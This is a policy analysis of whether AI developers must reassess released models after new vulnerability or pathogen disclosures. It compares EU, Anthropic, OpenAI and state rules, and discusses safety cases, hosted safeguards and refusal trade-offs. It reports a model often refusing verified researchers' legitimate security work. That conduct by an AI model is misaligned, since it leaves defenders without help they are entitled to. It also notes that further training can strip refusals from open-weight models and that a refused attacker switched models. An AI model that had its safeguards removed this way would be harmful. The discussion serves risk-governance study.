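| European Commission's code | Framework review at least every 12 months; model report every six months, with exceptions | Release, significant update or material change in capabilities | Serious incident or near miss | Material change in the model's risks |
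| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every three to six months | Significantly more capable or riskier model | No separate trigger | Only through the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No fixed date for released models | New or significantly changed deployment, including release of the weights | Evidence that safeguards aren't working | New ways to draw out a model's abilities |
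| OpenAI's Governance Framework | Model report check every six months; framework review every 12 | Further training or new uses that materially change the risk | Serious incident | Optional quick test if the risk may have changed |
| California and New York laws | Framework review every year | New or substantially modified model | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No express duty |

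### Does a new disclosure count?

Under the EU code, newly published vulnerabilities or pathogen data can reasonably be treated as grounds for an early review. Signatories must review their framework early if a model's systemic risks "have changed or are likely to change materially". The code's examples are safeguards that have become less effective and models with changed capabilities, but it doesn't limit the duty to them.

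That review concerns a developer's general procedures. Measure 7.6 deals with individual models and requires a new assessment when something has "materially undermined" the reasons for accepting a model's risks. One of its examples is a development that makes earlier evaluations a poor guide to the real world. This may happen when a developer tests a model without a certain kind of information and people then publish a great deal of it.

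The code requires signatories to gather information from outside the model, for example through web searches and literature reviews. Its suggested trigger points concern matters such as time, computing power and user access, not what the public knows. But a developer that learns from this research that its model has become much more useful to attackers can't easily claim that its old reasons for accepting the risk still hold, even if the weights and capabilities haven't changed.

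The word "materially" excludes most single disclosures. The systemic risks in OpenAI's framework for complying with these rules include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The documented harm from the PaperCut campaign was serious but probably far below that level. A developer that judges each advisory separately might therefore never reassess its model, even if thousands of advisories together had greatly increased the danger. The number of publicly known, unpatched flaws that a model can exploit would be a better test of materiality than the severity of any one of them.

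The duties to monitor and report incidents don't fill this gap. Signatories must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But an advisory isn't an incident, and by the time an incident occurs, attackers have already used the information in the advisory.

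OpenAI's Governance Framework interprets the EU duty more narrowly than the duty's wording allows. It gives three examples of events that could undermine OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk: further training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. None is a change in public information. OpenAI also plans to check every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". For a model with fixed weights, that exception could mean the six-month check never leads to an update. OpenAI says it "may" run quick tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed, so the framework permits a test after a disclosure but doesn't require one.

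OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This agrees with the argument that a model can later succeed at tasks it failed at release, but it doesn't settle when to repeat the test. OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation techniques, meaning ways of getting a model to perform at its best. Project Naptime's agent framework, which greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws, would count as such a technique, but a security advisory about a single program probably wouldn't.

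Anthropic's regular reports will eventually account for newly published findings, but this can take months. Each report covers the company's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If someone publishes a dangerous finding the day after the cutoff, Anthropic could take about seven months to publish an analysis that includes it, whereas the PaperCut attacker began work four days after the advisory.

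Anthropic's policy also covers biology better than software. Its four thresholds concern known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic must therefore consider biological weapons in each Risk Report, and new pathogen data could affect that analysis, but the policy doesn't require an equivalent analysis of software vulnerabilities.

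### Can publication make the model look safer?

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law excludes information that a model outputs if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that only repeats an advisory therefore adds nothing to the risk as the law defines it. The exclusion doesn't cover a working exploit that the model writes from the advisory, at least until someone publishes a similar one.

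A new publication can increase the total danger while reducing the part that the model adds. Suppose that novices succeed at a harmful task 2% of the time without a model and 10% with one, and that a detailed new publication raises these rates to 9% and 12%. The model's contribution falls from 8 percentage points to 3, because the publication now gives novices most of the help they need.

OpenAI's biological threshold instead measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, which later publications can't raise. If novices would have succeeded 2% of the time in 2021, the model's measured contribution in the example rises from 8 points to 10. A fixed baseline makes a reassessment more likely to show an increase, but it also credits the model with help that people could get from the publication alone. A developer would need both baselines to decide what to do, because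 the moving one is better for estimating what restricting the model would achieve and the fixed one is better for noticing that the world has become more dangerous.

### Tying the safety argument to events

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., December 2024) proposes a way to decide when to reopen an assessment. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In other industries, companies usually write one before a product goes into use and seldom revise it. The paper adapts a method from self-driving cars, in which the developer links claims in the argument to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that depended on it, and people decide whether the argument still holds.

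Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a safety case for offensive cyber capabilities. The same method could make the PaperCut advisory a reason to reopen a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its hosted model gives attackers little help against widely used server software. That claim depends on the model being unable to turn new advisories for such software into working attacks. The indicator is the number of new flaws that the model can exploit using their advisories, and the limit is zero.

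On 27 August, PaperCut publishes its advisory. It meets the developer's rule for selecting advisories to test because outsiders can use the flaws to run commands on many servers without logging in. The developer gives the unchanged model the advisory and both versions of the software on an isolated network. If the model fails after an agreed number of tries, the developer records the result and the claim stands for now. If it succeeds, the count rises to one and the developer reopens the safety case. The developer must add a safeguard, restrict access, or show that its existing filters would have stopped the request.

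The real attacker began work on 31 August. A developer that finished its test in two days would have had two more days to respond before then, but a six-monthly review would have come far too late.

The developer couldn't test every advisory, since 10,740 CVEs appeared in August alone. If the rule selected 1% of them, the developer would have about 107 to test that month. An automated system would cost about $300 at CVE-Genie's average of $2.77 per CVE, but CVE-Genie failed on roughly half of the CVEs it tried. If experts had to set up the remaining 52 by hand, at 5 to 24 hours each, the work would take about 260 to 1,250 hours, or two to eight people working full time that month. A large AI company could afford that, but a small developer of open-weight models might not be able to.

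Each indicator should trigger a small test rather than a full reassessment. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval led teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing. A full reassessment after every serious advisory would make that problem much worse.

Parts of this approach already appear in company policies. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it promises to record "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If it listed a particular kind of disclosure among those conditions, it would find it hard to dismiss such a disclosure as irrelevant later. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses safety cases and provides for revising them after a model is in use, but it doesn't name new disclosures as a reason to.

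The approach works only for changes that someone thought to measure. A developer that watches the CVE catalogue could miss a patch whose author hasn't said that it fixes a security flaw. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument has to be right, especially where the possible harm is severe, because updating can't fix a flawed one. In biology, a developer can't safely test a dangerous finding in full a few days after publication. It could ask specialists to review the finding and give the model harmless tasks that need similar skills, but the result would be less certain than testing whether a software exploit works.

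### What can a developer change after release?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the software around it without altering the weights, but people who have downloaded a model control that software themselves.

| Response | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain requests | The developer can change filters for all users at once | Users can leave out or remove the filters |
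| Limit web search | The developer can do this, but users can still paste in documents | Users choose their own search tools |
| Restrict some uses to approved people | The developer can require identity checks | The developer can't restrict existing copies |
| Look for misuse | The developer can review activity and close accounts | Investigators have to rely on evidence from attacks |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can stop offering it, but existing copies remain |
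| Patch the exposed systems | Protects against misuse of the model | Protects against misuse of the model |

Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer plan for hosted safeguards, dating from October 2024. The first layer varies access by user. The second uses classifiers, small models that check requests and answers for harmful content in real time. The third examines conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and the fourth responds to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The plan includes retraining the classifiers on new patterns of misuse. A developer could do the same after a dangerous disclosure, for instance by training a classifier to recognise attempts to exploit the newly published flaw.

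Turning off web search would do much less, because users could still paste in an advisory. It would also stop defenders from using the model to check for new patches. Filters that act on what the user wants the model to produce, such as a working exploit, don't depend on how the advisory reached the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three arguments a company might make about malicious users: that the model reliably refuses harmful tasks, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are published, the company can't monitor downloaded copies or control who uses them. The first argument also becomes weaker, because anyone can train the model further to stop it from refusing. OpenAI therefore treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it plans to include further training in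 its tests of models whose weights it will release.

Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can still add filters or close accounts. These measures would stop a careless attacker, but a determined one can download the weights and run them privately. The developer can also release a safer version, though nobody has to switch to it.

For open-weight models, a reassessment is therefore mainly useful for directing the defence. If testers find that a widely downloaded model can exploit 107 of the flaws published in a month, they can tell organisations to patch those first. If organisations then cut the average patching time for just these flaws from about two months to one, the number of unpatched flaws that the model can exploit would settle at about 107 instead of the 219 estimated earlier, without any change to the model. Testers would have to share the results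 carefully, because an attacker could use the same list to choose targets.

New pathogen data leaves fewer options than a new software vulnerability, because nobody can protect a whole population within a month the way they might patch software. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model with strong biological skills should therefore leave a larger safety margin than for a hosted model, to allow for findings that people will publish over all the years in which someone might still run a copy.

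### Should hosted models refuse security work?

The argument for restrictions is strongest just after a disclosure, when most systems are still unpatched. If a filter delays attackers by a few weeks, many organisations can install the fix first. The most capable models also tend to be hosted, so restricting them denies attackers the best help. OpenAI judged that its hosted model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Unrestricted access to such a model would be dangerous even without new advisories.

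But defenders need help with the same documents. A Linux distributor compares two versions of a program to copy the fix into an older version, just as an attacker compares them to find the flaw. A security team may run an exploit on its own server to confirm that the patch worked. The request often doesn't show whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

Checking users' identities helps only partly. Claude Opus 5 often refused requests from the *MobileCybench* researchers even though they had verified access. Smaller organisations may never apply for such access. Nearly half of the PaperCut installations that the attacker broke into were in education, and many schools have no security specialist who could pass a check. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* rejects both unrestricted release and a system that limits advanced cyber capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations",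 arguing that national resilience depends on a broad range of defenders.

Restrictions also achieve less when attackers can switch models as easily as Madhavapeddy did after Claude Fable refused him. The benefit of blocking a hosted model therefore depends on how much better it is than the best downloadable one. On CyberGym, the best open-source model's self-reported score in June was about a sixth lower than Claude Mythos Preview's. If real attacks showed the same gap, forcing an attacker to switch would prevent only about a sixth of their otherwise successful attacks.

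Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model for an exploit for a new flaw, and ten are attackers and 990 are defenders. A filter blocks nine of the attackers and 198 (20%) of the defenders, or 22 defenders for every attacker. The filter is probably worthwhile if one of the nine would otherwise have broken into hundreds of servers and the blocked defenders lose only a day while the developer checks who they are. It probably does more harm than good if all nine switch to a downloaded model that afternoon and the 198 defenders have to patch without help.

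Developers can reduce this drawback by restricting particular tasks instead of the whole subject. Anyone should be able to get help understanding an advisory, finding out whether their software is affected, and installing the patch. Developers have better reason to require proof of identity from someone who wants a working exploit or a tool that attacks many servers, and to be strictest in the first weeks after disclosure. They could relax these limits for a particular flaw once most systems have the patch, or once a downloadable model can write the exploit as well.
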